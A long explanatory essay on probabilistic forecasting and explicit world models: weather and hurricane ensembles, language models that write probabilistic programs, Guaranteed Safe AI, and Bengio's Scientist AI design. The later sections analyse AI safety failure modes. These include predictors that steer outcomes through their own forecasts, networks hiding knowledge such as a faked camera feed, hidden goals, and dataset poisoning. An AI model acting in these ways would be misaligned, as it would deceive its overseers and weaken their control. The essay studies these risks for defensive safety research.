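A global weather model can issue a forecast four times a day for about a million locations, and every outcome is known within 15 days. Weather agencies also publish decades of records to score forecasts against. Neighbouring places have similar weather, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts, but still vastly more than four robot trajectories would provide. Forecasts of political and economic events may take years to resolve.

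*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, the method behind Google DeepMind's current weather models. FGN uses four separately trained networks to represent uncertainty from ignorance, and gives each one 32 random numbers at every six-hour step to represent uncertainty from chance. Each network produced 14 forecasts, making an ensemble of 56. Training used the CRPS as its score, and the last stages used rollouts of up to eight steps so that the networks learned to handle their own errors.

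The researchers fixed FGN's design before testing it on data from 2023, which they had not used in training. Its spread-to-error ratio stayed close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, and its CRPS was 6.5% better on average than that of DeepMind's earlier model, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023). When checking forecasts for 2022, Alet and colleagues had noticed that one of the four networks produced unstable rollouts and trained a replacement, so the published calibration depended on someone inspecting each network.

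Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios within 4% of 1 from the third day onward, but the ensemble became too narrow when the developers removed either of two design features. The developers also checked whether the truth is equally likely to fall at any rank among the sorted members, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the ratio. Another ensemble, in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), was overconfident at the start of the forecast, with ratios of 0.43 to 0.68, but about right a day later, with ratios of 0.91 to 1.10.

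### Scoring a hurricane model in public

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) accompanied an August paper in *Nature* about an FGN model for tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind now runs 1,000 forecasts for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. If the model gives an outcome a 1% chance, a set of 50 forecasts would miss it about 60% of the time, while about ten of 1,000 forecasts would include it.

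The US National Hurricane Center scores DeepMind's ensemble model alongside its own forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 season, in which the centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts. In the Atlantic, the ensemble mean slightly beat the official track forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the first few storms in each ocean because the model was not yet available. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) used figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, to report that the model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other public model in the 2026 season as of September 6.

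This scoring is public but not quite independent, because DeepMind lists Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin among its co-authors on the *Nature* paper. An outsider can repeat the calculation using the published forecasts and storm records.

A bigger limitation for judging uncertainty is that these scores evaluate only the ensemble's mean. They can't show whether a storm hits a town 10% of the time when 100 of the 1,000 forecasts predict a hit. The centre publishes that kind of check for its own forecasters, who made 664 predictions in 2025 of whether an Atlantic disturbance would become a tropical cyclone. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. For the AI models, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) scored whole distributions on 178 cyclones. Two operational models had a better CRPS than the European weather centre's physics-based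 ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than worldwide.

The cyclone tests also found an error that the models share. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that the operational models' storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, the historical record that supplied most of their training data, even after fine-tuning on newer data. A larger ensemble would not correct this bias. DeepMind's cyclone model was also trained on expert records of nearly 5,000 storms, and its strength forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were about as good as the official ones at most lead times. The extra records are a plausible reason, but the season's scores can't separate their effect from that of the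 model's design.

### What a reader can see in a latent state

FGN's weather state consists of named quantities. At each location, it has six atmospheric variables, including temperature and wind, at 13 heights, plus six surface variables. A meteorologist can plot any of them at any six-hour step of a rollout, compare them with what happened and see where the forecast first went wrong. The calculation between steps is as unreadable as in any large network. Google DeepMind has released the weights, so outsiders can rerun the model, but the company calls it an open research question how the model forecasts storms so accurately from data on a 28-kilometre grid.

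The parts of a robot's latent state usually don't even have names. Decoding the state produces a picture, which may look right even if nothing in the state represents that one block is leaning on another. Confidence estimates in latent space are also hard to interpret. Mei and colleagues had to translate theirs into colours, and the resulting map shows where the model is unsure but not why. Someone with access to the model can change the robot's proposed push and see whether the predicted picture changes. This tests the prediction but doesn't identify the reason for it.

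## Writing the reasoning down as an explicit probability model

A language model can write down the assumptions behind a probability, including the variables, how they depend on each other and the numbers, and leave the calculation to a separate program. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed this division of labour. One part of the system translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how a situation could have arisen, including its chance events. The other part works out which possibilities fit the evidence. People can then read and rerun the calculation, but the language model's choice of assumptions still comes from a network that nobody can read.

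### Two reports of the same claim

Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and that a source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two sources assert it. A probabilistic program for this needs five lines:

```
claim    = flip(0.2)
report_1 = flip(0.8) if claim else flip(0.1)
report_2 = flip(0.8) if claim else flip(0.1)
condition(report_1 and report_2)
query(claim)
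```

Here flip(0.2) returns true 20% of the time. The simplest way to get the answer is rejection sampling, which runs the first three lines many times, throws away the runs that don't match the evidence, and counts the rest. In 1,000 runs, the claim will be true about 200 times, and both sources will report it in about 128 of those (200 × 0.8 × 0.8). It will be false about 800 times, and both will report it in about 8. The claim is true in 128 of the 136 remaining runs, or 94%. With only one report, the counts would be 160 and 80, which gives 67%.

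The third line assumes that the second source checked the claim independently. If it copied the first source, the line should read "report_2 = report_1", and the answer goes back to 67%. A critic who suspects copying can change that line and rerun the program without knowing anything about the language model that wrote it. The critic can also enter a probability of copying:

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Probability that the claim is true |
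|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.67 |

The assumption matters more as reports accumulate. If nine outlets copied one report and the program treated all ten as independent, it would give odds of about 270 million to 1 in favour of the claim, when the correct odds are still 2 to 1, or 67%.

### From a question to a program

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a full pipeline and tested it on short stories about sports contests. Each story described who had beaten whom, and the questions asked how strong a player was or who would win the next match. The pipeline has five steps:

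1. The language model turns each observation and question into a line of code, using names such as "strength" that it will define later.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in ordinary language, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists the variables and which of them depend on which.
4. It writes a program that defines every variable.
5. A separate inference program conditions on the observations and computes a distribution over answers.

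The language model scores several candidates for the early steps, but the pipeline accepts the first complete program that runs and returns an answer. If a language model then puts the result into prose, someone also has to check that the prose states the number the program computed.

The pipeline's answers were closer to people's judgments than the answers its language model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave on its own, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. This held even when other participants had added unexpected details to the stories, such as injuries. Wong and colleagues wanted to explain how people reason, and the result is good evidence for that purpose. It doesn't show that the pipeline's answers are accurate, since people can be wrong about who will win. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) has a similar aim and finds that probabilistic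 reasoning over hypotheses written partly in language and partly in code best explains people's behaviour in a range of tasks.

### Comparisons with direct answers

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, used simpler models for choices between two outcomes, such as whether or not to build a charging station at a certain place. The language model lists relevant factors and rates combinations of them in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The system converts the words to numbers and uses them to estimate pⱼ, the probability of the outcome given factor j alone. It then combines the factors that apply:

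P = ∏pⱼ / (∏pⱼ + ∏(1 − pⱼ))

The formula assumes that each outcome has a prior probability of 50% and that the factors are independent. Under these assumptions, two factors at 75% combine to give 90%. But "near a motorway" and "heavy traffic" may be largely the same fact, which the formula would then count twice, just as the program counted a copied report twice.

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD against people's judgments of which of two conditions supported an outcome more strongly, or whether both supported it equally. BIRD scored 0.59 on F1, which measures agreement with those judgments. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gets 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and then stated a probability for each condition. However, the test included only conditions that BIRD could match to at least one of its factors.

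*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) restores the unmatched conditions. With the language model Qwen2.5-72B, BIRD then scored 0.42, below the 0.47 the model got by stating probabilities directly. Forcing BIRD to match every condition to some factor raised its score to 0.53. ANCHOR, which generates more factors and groups related ones under shared causes, scored 0.61. Removing the part of ANCHOR that models dependence through shared causes lowered its score by 0.09 with this model but by only 0.01 with a smaller one.

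These preference tests measure ranking, not calibration. *CHAIN* (2026) does compare forecasts with outcomes. Its method, which uses a graph of causes and times, lowered the Brier score from 0.253 for a language model's direct forecasts to 0.202 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.5%. The direct forecasts were a weak baseline, though, since always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

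Poor arithmetic may no longer be a good reason to keep inference outside the language model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which the model identifies a made-up protein from experimental results. The evaluators set the probabilities, so they could compute the correct posterior after each result. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning models computed the simpler posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

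Filbry and colleagues conclude that separate systems for updating beliefs may be unnecessary. This seems right for accuracy. But a model that runs code already does part of the inference outside its own network, and an operator who saves the code can inspect it. ProteinWorld also sets the prior, while in most real questions somebody has to choose it.

That choice probably explains a result that seems to point the other way. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) compared models' direct answers to questions about everyday scenarios with the posteriors of model-written programs, which they treated as the truth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from those posteriors than the answers of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The scenarios describe sparse evidence in words, so whoever writes the program has to supply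 many of the numbers, and Gemini may have made different assumptions without reasoning any worse.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned small models to output the programs' posteriors directly. This improved calibration on outside benchmarks, even before temperature scaling. But it loses the advantage of an explicit model, because the fine-tuned network returns a number without a program that a critic could change.

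### Levels of world model in Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to use explicit models to control powerful AI systems. A verifier would have to prove that a system meets a safety specification, or put a limit on the probability that it doesn't, according to a world model. The guarantee is only as good as that world model, so they grade the possible kinds by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

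| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal probability models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more causal probability models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
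| 5 | None; the safety specification must hold in every possible world |

Most learned simulators for robots are at Level 1. Programs written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, has developed a related approach in his Scientist AI proposal.

It is doubtful whether such models can be accurate when the system deals with people or whole economies. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring a proof of safety for each. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. Worden's requirements add to the difficulty. He argues that a world model has to predict how people will react, because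 AI causes harm in the social world as much as in the physical one. He also argues that the model must use symbols or ordinary software instead of a neural network, because otherwise nobody could prove anything about it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%, and somebody still has to justify that value of ε.

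They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might be an unreadable network. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models, other things being equal, but it doesn't make the assumptions accurate enough for a guarantee.

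### Missing variables and invented links

A program shows only what its author put in, so a reader can check every line without noticing that something is missing. In the five-line example, suppose a third source independently checked the claim and did not report it. If a source that checks a claim does not report it with probability 0.2 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the posterior should be 78% instead of 94%.

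Language models are more accurate on the direction of a causal link than on whether the link exists. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested this on standard networks whose links researchers already know. The language model's accuracy averaged 93.3% on direction but only 66.4% on existence, with a low of 43.9% on existence in one network. Some of the mistakes are plausible, and a reader who shares the intuition behind them will approve them too. For example, a kinked breathing tube could well seem to be an indirect cause of a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen, but the medical network in the test has no such link.

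### Where the numbers came from

The program shows how 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 lead to 67%, but it gives no evidence for those three inputs. If the source asserts false claims 30% of the time instead of 10%, one report raises the probability to only 40%. When a language model supplies these numbers, they need to be tested against known answers, like any other confidence it states.

Simulating many cases from the probability model can't replace that test. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) has a language model fill in the probability tables of a network of customer decisions, then simulates 100,000 cases from those tables. It warns that the simulation can't show whether real customers behave as simulated, and proposes updating the tables with real data.

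*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes giving each number its own published source. In its example, a security camera films someone carrying a box to the gate at 22:04. The police publish the burglary rate, the delivery company publishes its usual delivery hours, and the household's own records show whether it is expecting a parcel. If the household cancels the order, the model updates that belief and the probability of a burglar, and keeps a record of why they changed. Soru has not tested the proposal in experiments, and lists several unsolved problems, including where the numbers come from, how much computation the answers require, and how to tell when two records refer to the same thing.

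### Programs that run but are wrong

A probabilistic program can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked nine language models to write 45 such programs each from short descriptions. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran. Of the programs that ran, 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong. Ordinary software tests, which checked that the code ran and returned numbers in the right format, caught none of them.

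A typical mistake is to use a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, for counts whose variance is larger than their mean. If a shop gets 10 complaints a day on average with a variance of 40, the program will underestimate how often days with very many complaints occur. The correct program may differ by a single word. A posterior predictive check can reveal the mistake by generating artificial data from the fitted program and comparing its spread with that of the real data.

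Xu and colleagues combined such checks with others and detected 62% to 78% of planted errors without a correct program to compare against. When given the results, the seven more capable language models repaired 84% of 98 faulty programs. They repaired 46% when told only that the program might be wrong and 36% when told that it had passed the ordinary tests, so a developer who relies on those tests may do worse than one who runs none.

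Predictive checks can miss causal errors. A program in which the barometer causes the rain can fit the weather records as well as one in which air pressure affects both. Only the mistaken program predicts that turning the needle by hand will bring rain. Predictive checks also don't show whether the program answers the user's question. When a program is translated from one programming language to another, researchers can run both versions and compare the results, as *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) does for existing statistical models that needed little or no change. They can't do this when the program is written from a question in English, because there is no original program to run.

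### Approximate answers and very large models

Inference programs often return approximate answers, and it can be hard to judge how accurate they are. Rejection sampling kept 136 of 1,000 runs in the two-report example. It would keep about 21 with ten independent reports, and may keep none with more detailed evidence. Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their most complex sports experiment because sampling took so long.

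Larger models usually need Markov chain methods, which move step by step through the possible values and visit the more likely ones more often. A standard check is to run several chains and compare them with a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when they agree. Xu and colleagues required a value below 1.05. One badly arranged program ran but had an R-hat of 1.15, so its answers were unreliable. For some kinds of model, the chains failed to settle even when the program was correct. Chains can also agree and still be wrong, because they can all miss the same region.

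Checking a program's inference doesn't check its assumptions. Simulation-based calibration draws values from the program's own prior, generates data from them and tests whether inference recovers them properly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it detected only 5% of the planted errors, because a program can be internally consistent but wrong about the data it is meant to model.

A large model is also too big for anyone to read in full. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities, and a model of a city or an economy would have thousands of variables. Software can search for the probabilities that most affect a particular answer and show those to a person, but the search covers only variables in the model, so it would not have found the third source that stayed silent.

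## Training a predictor that must explain its probabilities: the Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is a proposed system that is meant to keep the readable steps of an explicit probability model without being limited to the variables that somebody wrote down. A neural network would learn to assign a probability to any true-or-false statement in ordinary language, and it could support that probability with other statements, each with its own probability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the work at LawZero, a research organisation he founded. Nobody has published a working version, so any assessment has to rest mostly on the design and the arguments for it.

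### From a world model to a Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scientist AI with two components. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, and give more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine, a neural network, would answer questions by approximating the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. The paper compares this to Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large network. That network can practise on as many simulated games as the developer has the computing power to run. In the same way, the world model would generate artificial data to train the inference machine.

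That paper contains no equations, while the 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is much more formal and rearranges the parts of the system. Bengio and colleagues now put one network, the Predictor, at the centre and train it on records about the world. A second model, the Explainer, generates statements that might help with a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Complete theories still appear in the mathematics, but the system never has to write one out.

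The 2026 version also changed how the system handles forecasts that affect their own outcome. Suppose a gloomy forecast about a bank would make customers withdraw their money, which makes the bank more likely to fail. The 2025 paper suggested asking about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a particular number, and the system looks for a number that remains correct once published. If publishing a probability q makes the bank's chance of failing 0.1 + 0.5q, only 20% remains correct. Other cases have several solutions or none, and then ordinary software outside the Predictor chooses by written rules that people can audit.

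### Recording who said what

Most text shows only that somebody said something. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. Contextualization rewrites claims in the training data as records that somebody made them, with the source, place and date. It states as facts only direct measurements, the results of programs that have been run, and proven statements.

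If people flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to say so. A Predictor trained on contextualized records would learn that many people say the Earth is flat, but would still have to judge from all the evidence whether they are right.

To make the Predictor work on that question, the training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a source asserts X. Such a statement is called latent because no record contains it directly. If a hundred independent clinics report that a drug lowers blood pressure, the simplest explanation is probably that it does. If only the manufacturer reports it, the company's wish to sell the drug explains the report about equally well. A user can then ask how likely it is that the drug works, rather than what a doctor would probably say about it.

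Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm, and writing one could be hard. For example, a laboratory's published reading might be a direct measurement or only the laboratory's claim. If the software wrongly labels a claim as a measurement, the Predictor will treat it as certain. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks and more frequent abstention to limit the harm from such errors.

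### The posterior as the target

The Predictor's target is the posterior, written

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the dataset of n contextualized records, x is the context of a question and y is the statement in question. The prior is meant to favour causal models with short descriptions. If Q(y | x) is the Predictor's answer, the training objective J(Q) must be zero when Q equals Pₙ on every question, and positive otherwise.

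Averaging over theories matters most when they assign different probabilities to harm. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but one gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm and the other gives it 60%. The posterior probability of harm is the average of the two, 30.5%. Because both theories fit the data, ordinary training can settle on either one, and a network that settled on the first would output 1%.

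Nobody can calculate Pₙ for questions of any substantial size, so the training objective has to work without the right answers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to training methods with the right kind of optimum, including generative flow networks, which learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability. Researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for a small network to generate.

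### An answer with its parts

Suppose a user asks whether a conjecture is true. The Explainer proposes a proof sketch, and the Predictor gives the sketch a 70% chance of being valid. It gives the conjecture a 95% chance of being true if the sketch is valid and 40% if it isn't. The answer is then

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785.

A mathematician who finds a gap in the sketch might lower its chance of being valid to 20%, which reduces the answer to 51%. Another who accepts the 70% but thinks the conjecture is implausible if the sketch is invalid might replace the 40% with 10%, which gives 69.5%. The user can also ask where the 70% came from. If the sketch needs two lemmas, the Predictor might give the first an 87.5% chance of being true, and the second an 80% chance if the first is true. The chance that both are true is then 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7.

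When there are many latent statements, there are too many combinations of true and false to sum over, so the system samples them. It draws a truth value for each statement using the Predictor's probabilities, then uses the Predictor to compute the probability of the conjecture given those values. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

The Predictor can also answer the question directly, without the Explainer. The rules of probability require this direct answer to equal the average, so if it were 60%, at least one of the two would differ from the posterior. The design penalises such gaps during training. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models, which have had no such training, satisfy this rule when they must infer the latent variable from evidence in the prompt.

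When the system answers by averaging, its stated steps produce the number, which can't be said of most chatbots' explanations. But any explanation it adds after answering in one step may have played no part in the answer. Even with averaging, the 70%, 95% and 40% come from a network that nobody can read. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and expected the network's intuitive answers to remain generally uninterpretable unless a user kept asking for more detail. So the design still relies on unreadable judgments, but about smaller questions, which people may find easier to check.

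### Keeping consequences out of training

A developer might release two forecasting models and keep the more accurate one. If one model tends to predict bank failures that its own forecasts help cause, it may be more accurate for that reason, and the developer will have unintentionally selected a model that helps cause bank failures.

The Scientist AI design forbids this kind of selection. Training must not reward, penalise or choose a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers, a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. This rules out reinforcement learning toward real-world results and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. The Predictor can still learn to predict the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers. If people later observe such consequences, they can add them as ordinary records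 to the dataset for a new Predictor.

The formal definition uses relabellings that swap possible futures but leave the past and the prior unchanged. For every such relabelling, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled copy alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that these relabellings also leave the posterior unchanged.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the published forecast can influence. The prior stays the same if up and down are swapped. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally toward −5. But it could steer toward 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues say that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour alone.

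### Withholding an answer

A separate check, called the Guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. The designers name a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates its probability twice, once if the system releases the answer and once if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that the designers choose.

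A limit of 0.5 on the increase in log-odds would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the log-odds rise by 1.10. It would allow an answer that raises the probability from 20% to 20.2%, because the log-odds rise by only about 0.01, even though both answers add 0.2 percentage points of risk. A designer who cares about the expected number of disasters might want a second limit on the absolute increase. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe, which may be false in a medical emergency, for example. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

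The same check could screen the actions of other companies' AI agents. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said this would be the first use. The next step in the research would be to build an agent from the Predictor. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal.

### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough computation, the Predictor's answers get close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. Suppose an answer counts as a failure if the Predictor gives more than 95% where the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% where the posterior is above 10%. Every failure then involves a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the answer and the posterior. Under the assumption, gaps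 this large become rare, so failures do too. The same reasoning works for any other thresholds.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth. A posterior based on a bad prior or misleading records can be badly calibrated, and a Predictor that matched it perfectly would have the same errors.

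An operator could allow for the remaining gap by leaving a margin. If an action is acceptable only when the posterior probability of harm is below 1%, and the Predictor is within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, then the operator can approve actions that the Predictor rates below 0.6%. But this requires knowing that the error is at most 0.4 points, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

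### The safety bound

An accurate Predictor at the end of training would not rule out a dangerous one along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering, by more than a limit A_safe. They group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
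- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For instance, if in every band at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across bands can't be higher.

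The bound is reassuring only if both quantities are small. To suggest why R_shell should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

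I don't think this number should reassure anyone, because a neural network's errors are rarely independent. A single misconception, such as the belief that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, there is no estimate of R_shell. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had a similar worry that mismatches between a strong predictor's world model and reality could have the same effect as persistent goals, even if the system has no hidden goals.

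The theorem's bound concerns a Predictor that goes wrong in ways the evidence doesn't support. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so a Predictor's mistake doesn't count as dangerous if the data lead the posterior to make the same one. Bengio and colleagues exclude both deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data.

They also need the posterior itself to be safe behind the Guardrail over a whole deployment. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold.

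| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is unaffected by swapping futures that the prior can't distinguish | Proved |
| The prior and the dataset are neutral, and the data are informative enough | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proved, if the Predictor gets close to the posterior |
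| Training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors in a band by at most C_bad | Assumed |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| The posterior is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |

Researchers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow band, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small. Random networks almost never have the low losses that training reaches, so nobody can estimate the share of dangerous Predictors in those bands just by generating random networks and counting.

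### Does "X is true" mean that X is true?

Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all the records will be claims, so the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "most people say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the training forces it to use factual statements as explanations in every field, and that facts explain claims more simply than anything else does. One fact about a drug can account for independent reports in many languages and for measurements. A statement to which the Predictor had given some other meaning should fit some of this evidence badly.

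This reply is convincing where independent sources or measurements exist, but weaker where everyone learned a belief from the same teacher, because the shared teaching then explains their claims as well as the belief's truth would. For moral questions, Bengio and colleagues say outright that nothing guarantees convergence to the truth. They treat the general claim as something to test, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a statement changes the Predictor's answer.

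### Wrong priors and missing theories

Bengio and colleagues define honesty as fidelity to the posterior, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken if its prior is wrong or its records are biased. They assume that at least one possible causal model is correct and that nobody has chosen the data to produce a particular harm, which are strong assumptions for records drawn from the internet. Contextualization helps with false claims because a planted document is treated only as evidence that someone wrote it. However, a systematic attack on the dataset, or on the software that labels it, could still succeed.

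Even with a good prior, exact inference is infeasible. You may know how likely rain is to make the grass wet, but inferring rain from wet grass means considering snow, sprinklers and every other cause. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can climb the mountains already found but can't be sure there are no others. They proposed giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses so that it wouldn't overlook those. More computation should bring the answers closer to the posterior, but no one has shown how much is enough. In the meantime, the proposed protections are wider margins and more frequent abstention.

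### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a security system's network has detected signs that a burglar replaced the camera feed with an old recording. If its training rewarded answers that matched what people watching the feed would say, it may still answer that the room is safe. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of extracting such information and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

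In the Scientist AI design, a user would ask for the probability that "the recording is fake" rather than ask what a guard would say. The Explainer would have to state the latent claims it relied on, and the Predictor's probabilities for those claims would have to be consistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that this discourages misleading explanations, because an argument whose steps don't support its conclusion would violate the rules of probability.

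That holds only for inconsistent explanations. The system could assign a 1% chance to the recording being fake, and a 90% chance to a burglary if it is fake and 0.1% if it isn't, which makes the overall chance of a burglary about 1%. These numbers are coherent, but they are badly wrong if the network contains strong evidence of tampering. The objective is supposed to penalise such answers for differing from the posterior, but nobody can calculate the posterior to check.

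Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly meets the challenge. The network may hold information in a form that the Explainer can't put into words, and this isn't a failure under their definition of unjustified confidence. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden goal would have to cause many coordinated errors, which the safety bound covers. Their answer to the problem of hidden knowledge therefore also depends on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured.

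### Outside criticism and experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 version, argues that no amount of passively collected data can identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions. One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The 2026 design uses the order of events, and its dataset can include experiments people have run. The objection is still strong when nobody has run the right experiment to settle a question, and an honest Predictor should then give uncertain answers.

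The post also warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building a dangerous agent. The Guardrail is meant to catch such answers. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do in the user's position.

There is almost no experimental evidence for the Scientist AI design. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, which doesn't test the design but found that language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues say the evaluation of each component is under way, but LawZero has published no experiment that trains a Predictor on contextualized data.

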